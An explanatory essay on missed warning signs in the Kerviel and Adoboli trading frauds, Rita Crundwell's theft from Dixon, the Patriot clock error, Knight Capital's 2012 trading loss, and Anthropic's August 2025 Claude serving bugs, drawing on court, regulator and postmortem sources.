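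### The query he could not cancel

At the end of 2007 Kerviel was hiding his gain behind eight fictitious contracts with a combined face value of €80 billion. The contracts named ClickOptions as the counterparty, but the finance department was about to compare ClickOptions' books with the bank's again, so in early January he had the name changed to Baader, a small German broker. The bank had no agreement with Baader to exchange collateral, so its systems treated the contracts as extremely risky.

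On January 7 the risk department's daily report showed an exposure to Baader so large that staff suspected an error. An employee in the traders' support team asked Kerviel about it, and she later admitted that she had not understood his reply. On January 9 he cancelled the contracts. The alert disappeared from the next report, and the risk department considered the matter closed.

This time, the back office had already sent finance a copy of the data on January 8. Finance needed it to calculate the capital required to cover the bank's risks on December 31, for a ratio the bank had to publish. The eight contracts alone required €2.4 billion of capital, according to the Tribunal de grande instance de Paris. Cancelling them in January did not remove them from the year-end figures.

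The employee who made the calculation on January 15 could not understand Kerviel's explanation either, but took it to a manager. The next day several departments took up the question. Operations answered that everything was in order, relying on a document Kerviel had forged. Another finance employee telephoned him several times but could not make sense of his answers. That evening a colleague called an urgent meeting.

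At the meeting on January 17, Kerviel changed his story and said the real counterparty was Deutsche Bank, with which Société Générale did have a collateral agreement. That would have solved most of the capital problem, but finance asked him for a signed contract or other formal proof. On January 18 an employee on the trading side, surprised by the amounts and the use of a small broker, went to Kerviel's desk and pressed him. Kerviel sent him another forged email. That evening the managers agreed to call the Deutsche Bank trader whose name was on it. The head of Delta One, who had let the question of the two loans drop in July, spoke to the trader, who said he had made none of these trades.

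The people who asked in January had no special expertise in fraud. They persisted because the bank needed a correct figure, and several of them told colleagues they did not understand the answer. The decisive check was a call to the supposed counterparty, which staff could have made in May 2007, when Kerviel first forwarded forged emails.

He continued trading while they investigated, adding €8.15 billion to his position on January 17 and another €3.09 billion on January 18. When managers questioned him that weekend, he admitted only that he had been hiding a profit. Investigators working through the night found the €49 billion position themselves. The bank sold it from January 21 to 23, while markets were falling. According to the court, the position had already lost about €2.7 billion, and closing it cost another €3.6 billion. The gain from 2007 reduced the total loss to €4.9 billion.

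### Did his superiors know?

Kerviel told the police on January 26, 2008, that he could not believe his superiors were unaware of the amounts he was trading. He argued that small positions could not produce profits like his, and he listed the accounting discrepancies, the Eurex letters and other alerts that should have informed them. But in the same interviews he said that his superiors would have made him cut his positions if they had seen them without the fictitious trades. The Mail & Guardian reported that he also accused the bank of negligence for failing to detect his false trades, which is a different complaint from saying that his managers knew.

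The bank's inspectors concluded that neither Kerviel's superiors nor his fellow traders knew how large his positions were or how he hid them. They suspected his assistant, who belonged to the operations department and had sent him an email on December 31, 2007, with a subject line containing a figure very close to the hidden gain. The inspectors could not question the assistant about the email because of the criminal investigation, so they left the matter to the courts, where only Kerviel stood trial.

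Kerviel's superiors did know that he broke smaller rules. His first manager on the desk let him place bets that he opened and closed within the day, which was not part of his job. In July 2005 the same manager found that Kerviel had held about €10 million of Allianz shares overnight without offsetting the risk, and reprimanded him informally. As with the early O-ring flights at NASA, people found something that should not have happened and carried on.

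The bank's version is more convincing on the size of the positions, although its own employees wrote it and could not interview that first manager, who had left. The forged emails are weaker evidence than they seem, because Kerviel sent most of them to control staff, and managers could have known the truth even if those staff did not. His admission that his superiors would have stopped him is much harder to reconcile with the claim that they knew.

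In October 2010 the Paris court convicted Kerviel, sentenced him to five years in prison and ordered him to repay the whole €4.9 billion, The Connexion's *Trader to appeal against conviction* reported. The court rejected his defense that he had only done what everyone in finance was doing, according to The Independent's *€4.9bn fine for man who (almost) broke the bank*. On appeal in October 2012, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2012) again sentenced him to five years, two of them suspended, for breach of trust, forgery and fraudulently entering data in a computer system.

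The Cour de cassation (2014), France's highest court for criminal cases, upheld Kerviel's conviction but overturned the order that he repay the bank's entire loss, because the appeal judges had not taken the bank's own failings into account. In September 2016 the appeal court in Versailles reduced the damages to €1 million, finding that the bank's poor controls had contributed to its loss. That ruling supports Kerviel's complaint of negligence, but the judges could reach it without finding that his superiors knew what he was doing.

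### UBS in 2011

Other banks had the chance to learn from the case. In March 2008 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, published advice on rogue trading in response. That July the Swiss bank UBS reviewed its defenses. Three years later UBS lost $2.3 billion through Kweku Adoboli, a trader on its exchange-traded funds desk in London. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2012), which fined UBS £29.7 million, describes what happened in between.

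The 2008 review found no weakness at UBS that a rogue trader could systematically exploit for long. But it found that reports on cancelled and amended trades did not show abnormal patterns, that supervisors lacked good information, and that control staff did not challenge traders enough. It suggested a special review of the exchange-traded funds business. The FSA was satisfied with UBS's plans to fix these problems. Investigators later traced the concealed trading back to December 2008, five months after the review.

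In December 2010 UBS checked its progress and concluded that it had dealt with the weaknesses. Supervisors had a new computer system with reports and alerts, and control staff had been trained to challenge traders. UBS decided that the special review was unnecessary because internal auditors had recently covered the desk.

The new system's reports did not reach the right people. Adoboli's desk moved to another division in April 2011 and got a new supervisor in the United States. The reports on cancelled, amended and late trades in exchange-traded funds kept going to the old supervisor, who was no longer responsible for the desk. The equivalent report for futures did not work until August 26, and after that it went only to the traders themselves.

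The desk's revenue was $9 million in all of 2010 and $21 million in the first quarter of 2011. UBS had expected some increase, but nobody asked how the desk was making so much more money. Between June 23 and July 15, the desk exceeded its risk limits four times. One of those times, the supervisor congratulated the traders on the day's profit and reminded them that they needed permission to exceed the limit.

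Operations staff found some of Adoboli's fictitious trades when they compared records. A junior employee accepted his explanation, and the staff were used to many discrepancies from his desk. They also saw their main job as helping traders clear discrepancies, much as the middle office had at Société Générale. In August Adoboli asked the finance staff who verified traders' profits to make temporary adjustments worth $1.6 billion. A junior employee did not properly challenge the requests or pass them to a superior.

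Some alerts did reach more senior people. On August 19 the desk's supervisor learned that Adoboli had been recording trades with no counterparty. Adoboli said he had been too busy to enter the correct ones. His managers told him in writing that this was unacceptable but did not investigate properly. The same day, senior staff heard about a separate gap of 209 million Swiss francs in the July accounts. A risk committee discussed it and decided no money was at risk, and Adoboli cleared the gap on August 31. Escalation was not enough at UBS because the people who received the alerts did not find out whether his explanations were true.

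UBS discovered the trading on September 14, 2011. In 2012, a London jury convicted Adoboli of two counts of fraud and acquitted him of false accounting. The *Final Notice* (2015) from the FCA, the FSA's successor, records concurrent sentences of four and seven years.

UBS's internal auditors had noticed some of the weaknesses in time. In June 2010 they reported that supervisors did not always receive the reports they needed. They rated this a medium risk, so it did not go to the board's committees. The rating also let them close the issue on documentary evidence, without testing the repair, and they did. In July 2011 they reported a more serious problem, that managers had not decided who should check whether the alert system was receiving complete data. The deadline for fixing it was December 31.

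## Dixon, Illinois, 1990 to 2012: a trusted official and an account nobody else saw

One official, Rita Crundwell, ran the finances of Dixon, a city of about 16,000 people in northern Illinois, and stole $53.7 million from it between 1990 and 2012. Prosecutors believed this was the largest theft of public funds in the state's history. It lasted more than 21 years, far longer than the trading frauds at Barings and Société Générale, and ended after a colleague who was filling in for her asked a bank for the city's statements.

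### An account in the city's name

Crundwell joined the finance department in 1970, while still in high school, and became comptroller and treasurer in 1983. On December 18, 1990, she opened a bank account in the city's name called "RSCDA – Reserve Fund", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office press release *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*. The initials supposedly stood for Reserve Sewer Capital Development Account, but the city had no such account. Crundwell moved money from the city's real accounts into the one she had opened and spent it on a horse-breeding business, houses, vehicles and credit card bills.

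She admitted in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Plea Agreement* that she collected the city's mail to keep colleagues from seeing the account's statements. When she went on vacation, a relative or another employee collected the mail and set her letters aside.

She moved about $181,000 into the account in 1991, and the yearly amount peaked at $5.8 million in 2008. The FBI agent's affidavit, *Criminal Complaint* (Garry, 2012), traces $30.2 million of city money into the account between July 2006 and March 2012. Most of the damage therefore came late, as it did with Leeson and Kerviel, with more than half of the total taken in less than six years.

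The thefts averaged 28 percent of the city's budget over the last six years, according to the federal appeals court that reviewed her sentence (*United States v. Crundwell*, FindLaw). The percentage depends on what counts as the budget. Shaw Local (2012), a regional news outlet, described the $3.3 million that left the account in the seven months to March 2012 as about a third of the city's budget, which implies a much smaller budget than the court's figure does. By either measure, the sums were too large to be hidden among small errors.

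### What the council heard

City officials noticed that money was short. In budget meetings, Crundwell blamed the economy and the State of Illinois, which she said was late in passing on tax revenue. The city cut its street department from nine workers to six, and police went without equipment. Dixon had more than 100 miles of paved roads but resurfaced only 65 blocks in the decade before her arrest.

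Her excuse was hard to dismiss because it may have been partly true. In the plea agreement she admitted only that her theft was "part of the reason" for the shortfalls. Council members could have asked the state what it had paid and when, and worked out whether late payments explained the whole gap. They could also have checked the city's supposed purchases. In September 2009 Crundwell took $350,000 and covered it with a false invoice for a sewer project that the state had supposedly completed in Dixon. She spent $225,000 of the money on a horse named Pizzazzy Lady. The city's public works staff could probably have told the council that the sewer did not exist.

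The council received a treasurer's report every month, but Crundwell was the treasurer, and such a report can be accurate about every account it lists and still leave one out. She was also well liked. In 2011 a city commissioner praised her because "she looks after every tax dollar as if it were her own", a remark the appeals court later quoted.

She earned $80,000 a year but was openly wealthy. She supported more than 400 horses and told coworkers that the horses' success paid for her way of life. James Burke, who became mayor in 1999, had doubts. CPA Practice Advisor (2013), a trade publication for accountants, reports that in 2002 he had the city's accounting firm examine her credit card use, and that the firm found nothing improper. The review was sensible, but card spending doesn't show how many bank accounts a city has. "There wasn't anything to hang my hat on," Burke said later, according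 to the Associated Press (2012).

### The auditors and the bank

The accountants had more evidence than the mayor did. The accounting firm Clifton Gunderson, later part of CliftonLarsonAllen, audited Dixon's books until 2005 and kept working for the city afterward. Prosecutors counted 159 false state invoices that Crundwell made to satisfy the auditors, and the city's lawyers counted 179. The television station WQAD reported that the invoices had no state logo or phone number and misspelled the word "section". The city's lawyer, Devon Bruce, said that a two-minute call to the state's transportation department would have been enough to check them. Two Clifton employees testified that the firm had not verified the projects on the invoices, according to Shaw Local's *Dixon to recoup $40 million* (2013).

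Clifton's partners also handled Crundwell's personal tax returns. According to the city, a return prepared by one partner showed that she spent $304,329 more than she earned that year. The firm had evidence about both the city's missing money and Crundwell's unexplained spending, but nobody there connected the two.

In 2010 the firm learned about the account itself. Shaw Local (2013) reported that Megan Shank, a Clifton accountant, testified that the city's bank, Fifth Third, had identified an account that was not on the list of city accounts. She admitted that the firm had done nothing with this information. She agreed that someone should have investigated the account in an audit, and that this would probably have exposed the theft. According to Shaw Local, the city's lawyers alleged that the firm did make a few inquiries, and that Crundwell answered one by calling the account the "Reagan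 Statue Committee Fund". The answer was clever because the name matched the account's first three initials and suited a town proud of its connection to Reagan.

Clifton replied that it had not been auditing Dixon in 2010. Hancox (2013) explains in a blog post that the firm decided in 2005 that it was no longer independent enough under accounting standards to do the audit. A local accountant, Samuel Card, took over. Clifton said that from then on it only did compilations, which put a client's figures into financial statements with little or no checking. The city claimed that Clifton had continued to do the audits, and Card testified that he simply signed off on them. If Clifton and Card were both telling the truth, nobody really audited Dixon's books for the last seven years of the fraud.

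That defense does not cover the years before 2005, when Clifton was certainly the auditor. For that period, the firm argued that its audits "did not require the sort of detailed testing" that would have uncovered the fraud. It also said it had warned city officials in writing several times that duties in Crundwell's office were not segregated. If so, the council received a warning much like the one Barings' managers received in 1994 and, like them, did little about it. The appeals court disagreed with the firm about testing, writing that the spot checks required by auditing standards should have revealed the theft long before 2012.

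Fifth Third and the banks it had absorbed held the account for the whole period. Amanda Powers, a former branch manager, testified that a city account should have required a resolution from the city, and the city's lawyer said no one had produced one. She said the bank had also accepted unsigned checks and large checks made out only to "Treasurer". According to Shaw Local's *'Bad faith' shown by bank in Crundwell thefts?* (2013), she also said the bank could have listed all of the city's accounts within ten minutes by searching for the city's tax number. The bank answered that the city had been negligent, and that Illinois law protects a bank that deals in good faith with a dishonest official. This defense has some force because a teller might reasonably assume that a city's comptroller may move the city's money, but it is weaker for an account that paid for horses and jewelry for two decades.

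In September 2013 the defendants settled with the city for $40 million. CliftonLarsonAllen paid $35.15 million, Fifth Third $3.85 million and Card's firm $1 million. The bank admitted no liability, while CliftonLarsonAllen's chief executive spoke of "a shared responsibility". CliftonLarsonAllen had seen the invoices, the tax returns and the name of the account, and it paid nearly 88 percent of the settlement, which suggests that its lawyers expected a jury to blame it most. But the shares are only a rough guide to fault, because they also reflect the bank's legal protection and no court decided how much of the blame belonged to the city. The sale of Crundwell's property brought in about $10 million more, so Dixon recovered roughly $50 million before legal costs of about $10 million.

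### The request for every statement

In 2011 Crundwell took 12 weeks of unpaid leave on top of her four weeks of vacation. In October, while she was away, the city clerk, Kathe Swanson, prepared the monthly treasurer's report and asked Fifth Third for all the city's bank statements. One was for an account she did not recognize. It showed three deposits in September totaling $785,000, along with 84 checks and 40 withdrawals.

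According to Shaw Local's *Dixon mayor, clerk endured 6 months of silence* (2012), Swanson had prepared the report several times before without ever seeing this statement. Crundwell's absence alone had therefore not been enough to expose her. Earlier, the mail arrangements had worked, and Swanson had presumably not asked for every account. This time the request went straight to the bank, which had no reason to leave one out.

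Swanson took the statement to Burke, who asked whether it might belong to a project that neither of them knew about. She said she had looked at everything and could not connect it to anything the city was doing. Neither asked Crundwell about it, whereas staff at Société Générale and UBS had repeatedly taken their questions to the trader and accepted the answer, and Clifton had apparently done the same with Crundwell in 2010. Burke went to the FBI on November 18, partly because he did not want to start an investigation at city hall and then find that Crundwell had done nothing wrong.

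The FBI needed time to build a case, so Burke and Swanson kept quiet for five months while Crundwell went on stealing. Garry found that Crundwell moved about $3.6 million into the account between September 2011 and March 2012. Of the $3.3 million that left it, only about $74,000 paid for city business. Burke sat through budget workshops where officials discussed what to cut, and called the experience "almost surreal".

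FBI agents arrested Crundwell on April 17, 2012. She at first said she had started stealing in 1999 or 2000 and had taken about $10 million, and she admitted the rest only when investigators confronted her with evidence. She pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and in February 2013 a judge sentenced her to 19 years and 7 months in prison. President Biden commuted the sentence in December 2024, as Shaw Local's *From arrest to commutation* (2024) recounts.

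### Why banks send people on leave

Dixon benefited by luck from the kind of absence that bank regulators recommend as a rule. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) advises banks to keep employees in sensitive jobs away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks a year. The reason, according to the accompanying letter, is that most frauds "require the continual presence of the wrongdoer". A cashier who covers Monday's missing payment with Tuesday's receipts, for example, has to be there on Wednesday to cover Tuesday's. The Federal Reserve wrote the letter after criminal activity caused large trading losses at several firms.

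Crundwell had to intercept only one bank statement a month to hide her fraud, so a two-week vacation could easily fall between two statements. To allow for this, the Federal Reserve asks that the absence be long enough for all pending transactions to clear and for someone else to monitor them independently. Most of the benefit is lost if the work is left until the employee returns, or if the substitute relies on that employee's instructions. Barings missed a similar chance in January 1995, when nobody used Leeson's absence to go through his books.

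Job rotation, in which employees regularly exchange duties, works in much the same way and lasts longer. The new person has to make sense of the accounts, and the previous one knows this will happen, which may discourage fraud. Rotation is expensive because the organization needs at least two people who can do each job. A city like Dixon may not have them, but it could still have had the bank send copies of every statement directly to the mayor.

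### How unusual was Dixon?

The largest collection of comparable cases comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body whose members investigate fraud. Every two years it asks them about cases they have worked on and publishes the results as its *Report to the Nations*. The latest edition, *Occupational Fraud 2026*, covers 2,402 cases investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, in which employees, managers or owners defrauded their own organizations. The cases come from 143 countries and territories.

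The median fraud lasted 12 months and cost $104,000. A third came to light within six months, with a median loss of $40,000. Only 5 percent lasted more than five years, and their median loss was over $1.1 million. Dixon was therefore extreme in both length and cost, but it fits the general pattern that long frauds are expensive. The survey also shows how the frauds first came to light:

| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases | Median duration |
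|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| Accident | 4% | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring | 3% | 7 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |

More than half of the tips came from employees, and most of the others from customers, vendors or people who stayed anonymous. Dixon is hard to place in this table. The appeals court wrote that the bank statement reached the mayor "by accident", but Swanson was doing a routine review of documents, and her report to Burke was in effect a tip.

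External auditors rarely find these frauds, although 83 percent of the organizations had their financial statements audited externally. This gives some support to Clifton's claim that ordinary audits are not designed to catch theft, but an auditor who can reasonably miss $104,000 stolen from a large company should still notice when more than a quarter of a city's budget is missing.

Automated monitoring accounted for 3 percent of discoveries, although about half of the organizations had some kind of proactive data analysis. But the frauds it found had lasted only seven months. It may also stop some frauds so early that nobody hires an examiner, and the survey would not include those cases.

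ACFE's figures on leave and rotation need similar caution. Only 27 percent of the organizations, and 8 percent of those with fewer than 100 employees, required either one. Where the policy existed, the median loss was $65,000, compared with $128,000 elsewhere, and the median fraud lasted 8 months instead of 12. These differences are encouraging but don't prove that the policy caused them. Organizations with employee support programs also had median losses 36 percent lower than those without, although such programs are unlikely to detect false invoices. Some of the apparent benefit probably arises because organizations that adopt such measures are better run in general. The case for compulsory leave rests more on the mechanism, which Swanson's discovery illustrates.

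A more basic limit is that the survey contains only frauds that somebody found and an examiner investigated. ACFE acknowledges that its data do not represent all occupational fraud. The 12-month median therefore describes only the frauds that organizations caught, and the ones they have missed may last much longer. The share found through tips has the same problem, since frauds that no colleague or customer notices are less likely to be counted. Crundwell was stealing from Dixon when ACFE published each of its six editions between 1996 and 2010, but her case could not have appeared in any of them because nobody had caught her yet.

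## Three software failures: the Patriot clock in 1991, Knight Capital in 2012 and Claude in 2025

Leeson, Kerviel and Crundwell all tried to keep colleagues away from the records that would have exposed them. When software runs out of control, usually nobody is hiding the fault and everyone involved would be glad to learn of it, but organizations still miss it. A Patriot missile battery in 1991, the stockbroker Knight Capital in 2012 and the AI company Anthropic in 2025 all ran into trouble after engineers changed software that had worked well enough until then. In each case, some evidence of the fault reached the organization before the worst of the damage.

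### How a tenth of a second became half a kilometer

The Patriot is a US Army air defense system. On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, the attack also wounded 97 people, and the Army fired no Patriot missile at the Scud. Alpha Battery, which protected the Dhahran air base, had been looking for it in the wrong part of the sky. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the error to how the battery's computer kept time.

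When a Patriot radar detects something that might be a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should appear next. It then examines only a small area around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the computer confirms it as a Scud. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time since the last detection, so an error in the time moves the gate.

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But computers work in binary, where one tenth is an endless string of digits, 0.000110011001100…, just as one third is in decimal. The Patriot's computer, a 1970s design, kept only 24 bits and dropped the rest, so the stored number was too small by about 0.000000095. The clock lost that many seconds at every tick.

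In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times. The University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors* gives the multiplication:

0.000000095 × 100 × 60 × 60 × 10 ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO puts a Scud's speed at about 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 meters per second, so the missile travels about 575 meters in those 0.343 seconds. GAO's table gives a larger distance, 687 meters, which implies a speed of about 2,000 meters per second.

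| Hours of continuous running | Clock error in seconds | Shift of the range gate in meters, according to GAO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Army officials said the system would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, which happened after about 20 hours. At 100 hours the shift was five times as large, so the system would have lost the Scud whether the gate had moved 575 or 687 meters.

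In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), the computer scientist Robert Skeel pointed out that the clock error alone cannot explain the failure. Tracking depends on the time between two detections, and if both times are wrong by nearly the same amount, the error cancels. Suppose the radar detects a missile after exactly 100 hours, at 360,000 seconds, and again one second later. The faulty conversion gives 359,999.6567 and 360,000.6567, which still differ by one second to within a millionth of a second.

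Skeel made inquiries and learned why the errors had not cancelled. To help the Patriot cope with fast missiles such as Scuds, engineers had added a more accurate way of converting the clock time. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them. The old error was harmless as long as the whole program shared it, but now the computer could subtract a faulty time from an accurate one. In the example, it would subtract 359,999.6567 from 360,001 and get 1.3433 seconds.

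### A warning without a number

The Patriot's designers expected it to face Soviet aircraft in Europe, at speeds up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and to move after a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in place and ran for days. The Army had much to learn about how they would perform, but it collected little data from its own units. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders decided not to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. Their caution was understandable in a war, but the decision left the Army dependent on someone else's measurements.

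Israeli commanders did use recorders, and on February 11, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours of continuous running. Officials confirmed a loss of accuracy and released a correction five days later, on February 16. But they considered the Israeli experience atypical, because they assumed that other units did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time.

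GAO found that the officials never used the data to work out how long a Patriot could run before it stopped working. The calculation is simple, since a shift of 20 percent in eight hours is 2.5 percent an hour, which reaches 50 percent after 20 hours. On February 21 the office sent users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that better software was on its way. The message did not define "very long". Officials told GAO they had assumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to fail, so they saw no need for more detail.

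Alpha Battery had been running for over 100 hours when the Scud arrived, so its crew had last restarted it no later than about February 21, the day of the message. Restarting takes 60 to 90 seconds and sets the clock back to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack, because wartime transport was slow.

The missing number seems more important than the late delivery, though the delivery is the best-known part of the story. Staff in Huntsville knew that the error grew with running time, and the crew knew how long the battery had been on. Four days before the attack, a message telling crews to restart every eight hours would have let them keep the error small without new software. The battery would then have had a chance to try to intercept the Scud, though this might not have saved the people in the barracks. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether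 Patriots could hit Scuds even when they tracked them.

### One server out of eight

Knight Capital's software did its damage much faster. Knight, a broker in Jersey City, handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. On August 1, 2012, it lost more than $460 million through about 45 minutes of unintended trading. The main source is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Knight accepted the order in a settlement without admitting or denying its findings. The order's account begins in 2003.

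Knight used a program called a router to send orders to exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the router might split the order into ten orders of 100, send them out and stop when it had bought all 1,000. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the code that counted the shares already bought to another place in the program. This left Power Peg unable to detect when an order was complete, and the engineers did not retest it.

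In 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors, which was due to open on August 1. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its switch, a marker on each order that had once activated Power Peg. Reusing the switch was safe only if Power Peg had been removed. Knight installed the new code in stages from July 27, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight's procedures did not require it.

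The first evidence arrived at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, when one of Knight's internal systems began sending automatic emails about orders that some customers had sent for early trading. Each email referred to the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of these emails to a group of employees before the market opened at 9:30.

Nobody acted on the emails. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read such messages when they arrived. The SEC concluded that the emails, which named a function that had been out of use for nine years, were an opportunity to fix the fault before the opening. However, the order does not include the number of harmless messages the same employees received on an ordinary day. Each email may have been one of hundreds in an inbox, and harder to notice there than in a later investigation.

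### Forty-five minutes

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth received 212 small customer orders and kept trading on them long after they were filled. It made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, nearly 19,000 for each customer order. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders had been filled, but the router did not receive that information. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own.

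Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute of trading, though the final loss also depended on the prices at which it got rid of the shares, which its own trades had distorted. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than ten percent.

Senior employees saw almost at once that something was wrong, because a large position was building up at the market opening in the 33 Account, which held shares that Knight's systems could not match to a customer order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the trading. The monitoring screen did not display limits, raised no automatic alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. Since the account collected shares from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new shares were coming from.

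Knight's technicians then tried to repair the router while it was still trading, by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers went back to their old code, and new orders set off Power Peg on them as well. Undoing the latest change is usually a sensible response to a fault on a new program's first day, and it would have been right if all eight servers had been running that program. The 97 emails might have helped the technicians find the real cause, but nobody used them in the diagnosis.

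Knight had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system from the market, so they had to decide under pressure whether to shut off one of the firm's main links to the exchanges. They tried to fix it first. If they had disconnected the router and their diagnosis had turned out to be wrong, the firm would have lost some time and annoyed some customers.

### What the market access rule required

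The SEC had foreseen this kind of accident. In November 2010 it adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, for brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. Until then, some brokers let customers trade under the broker's name without checking the orders before they reached the market. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

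The main requirement was therefore that the checks work before an order leaves the firm. Reviewing completed trades is not enough. The broker must control the checks itself, with few exceptions, and must limit the use of its trading systems to authorized people. Staff who look for misconduct must receive reports of trades immediately. Most of the rule had applied since July 2011, and Knight believed it complied. The SEC disagreed on several points:

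| What the rule required | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Automatic blocks on orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit | Limits for some trading groups, but no firm-wide limit that could stop orders |
| Automatic blocks on orders with a mistaken price or size, and on duplicates | Checks on orders going into the router, but no adequate checks on orders coming out |
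| A written description of the controls | An incomplete and partly inaccurate document |
| A review of the controls at least once a year | Reviews that never considered whether the router might malfunction |
| A yearly certificate from the chief executive that the controls comply | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply |

A check on the router's output would have been a form of reconciliation, comparing the orders going in with the orders coming out. On August 1 the mismatch was enormous from the first minutes.

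Knight's reviews missed the gap because staff mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, which would not reveal a missing control. To find one, the reviewers would have had to start with the router and ask what would happen if it went wrong.

Knight had also had a warning. In October 2011 a trading desk accidentally kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether another system could send mistaken orders for a different reason. The SEC rightly criticized these responses as too narrow, because a general block on abnormal orders just before they left the firm could have limited both this loss and the one in 2012.

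Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC (2013) had brought under the rule. More than a decade later, compliance is still uneven. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists failings its examiners find. Some firms set limits too high to be useful, exempt certain kinds of order, or raise a limit for the day without making sure it is lowered again. FINRA recommends regularly testing whether the blocks stop an order.

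### Claude in August 2025

Knight's error was obvious to anyone who looked at its positions. Anthropic's was hard to see even for engineers who were searching for it. Anthropic makes Claude, a family of AI language models, and serves it to millions of people from several kinds of computer chips. In early August 2025 some users began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which the company published that September, explains that three separate faults had overlapped:

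| Fault | Models affected | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | From August 5, with a fix on September 4 that took longer to reach some platforms |
| A wrong setting made unsuitable words or characters likely, such as Thai letters in an English answer | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | August 25 to 28; August 25 to September 2 |
| A change to the way Claude picks its next word triggered a hidden bug that could drop the likeliest choice | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From August 25 or 26, with the change undone on September 4 for Haiku and September 12 for Opus |

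The last of these resembles the Patriot's half-finished correction. In December 2024 engineers noticed that Claude sometimes dropped its most probable next word, and added a workaround. The following August they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in another operation, which came and went depending on unrelated conditions, including whether debugging tools were on.

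The first fault initially sent about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong kind of server. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers caused many more requests to be misdirected. The share reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

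The damage was also uneven, because a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent back there. If 1,000 users send 100 requests each and 0.8 percent go wrong, there are 800 bad requests. If these fall at random, about 550 users get at least one, and most of those get only one or two. If each user always stays on the same server, eight users get only bad answers and the other 992 get none. The error rate is the same in both cases, but in the second, the eight users are certain that the product is broken while everyone they ask says it is fine.

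### Why tests and complaints did not isolate the faults

Before releasing a change, Anthropic ran standard test questions, had engineers try the system, and gave the new version to a small group first. The tests did not detect the decline that users were describing. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a damaged answer can still end up correct. It also admits that it relied too much on tests whose scores vary by chance.

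Suppose, for illustration, that Claude normally gets 80 percent of test questions right and a faulty server gets 60 percent. If 0.8 percent of questions go to faulty servers, the overall score falls by 0.16 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points, so the fall would be too small to notice. But a test of only 100 questions sent straight to a faulty server would show a drop of about 20 points, while chance would typically move the score by about five. Testing the affected servers directly would therefore have helped Anthropic more than using a longer test.

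Complaints might have filled the gap, but they were hard to interpret. The early ones looked like the usual variation in feedback. Later ones described different symptoms on different platforms and seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. Such rules are worth having, but they often kept engineers from examining the answers people were complaining about. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change to the servers.

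Such complaints also seem rarely to result from real faults. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, thought Anthropic's first admission notable because these complaints often turn out to be unfounded. That admission covered only 56.5 hours of trouble with the Opus models. On September 9, Anthropic told users about two more faults, one of them five weeks old, in its incident log *Model output quality* (2025), and thanked them for detailed reports that had helped to isolate the bugs.

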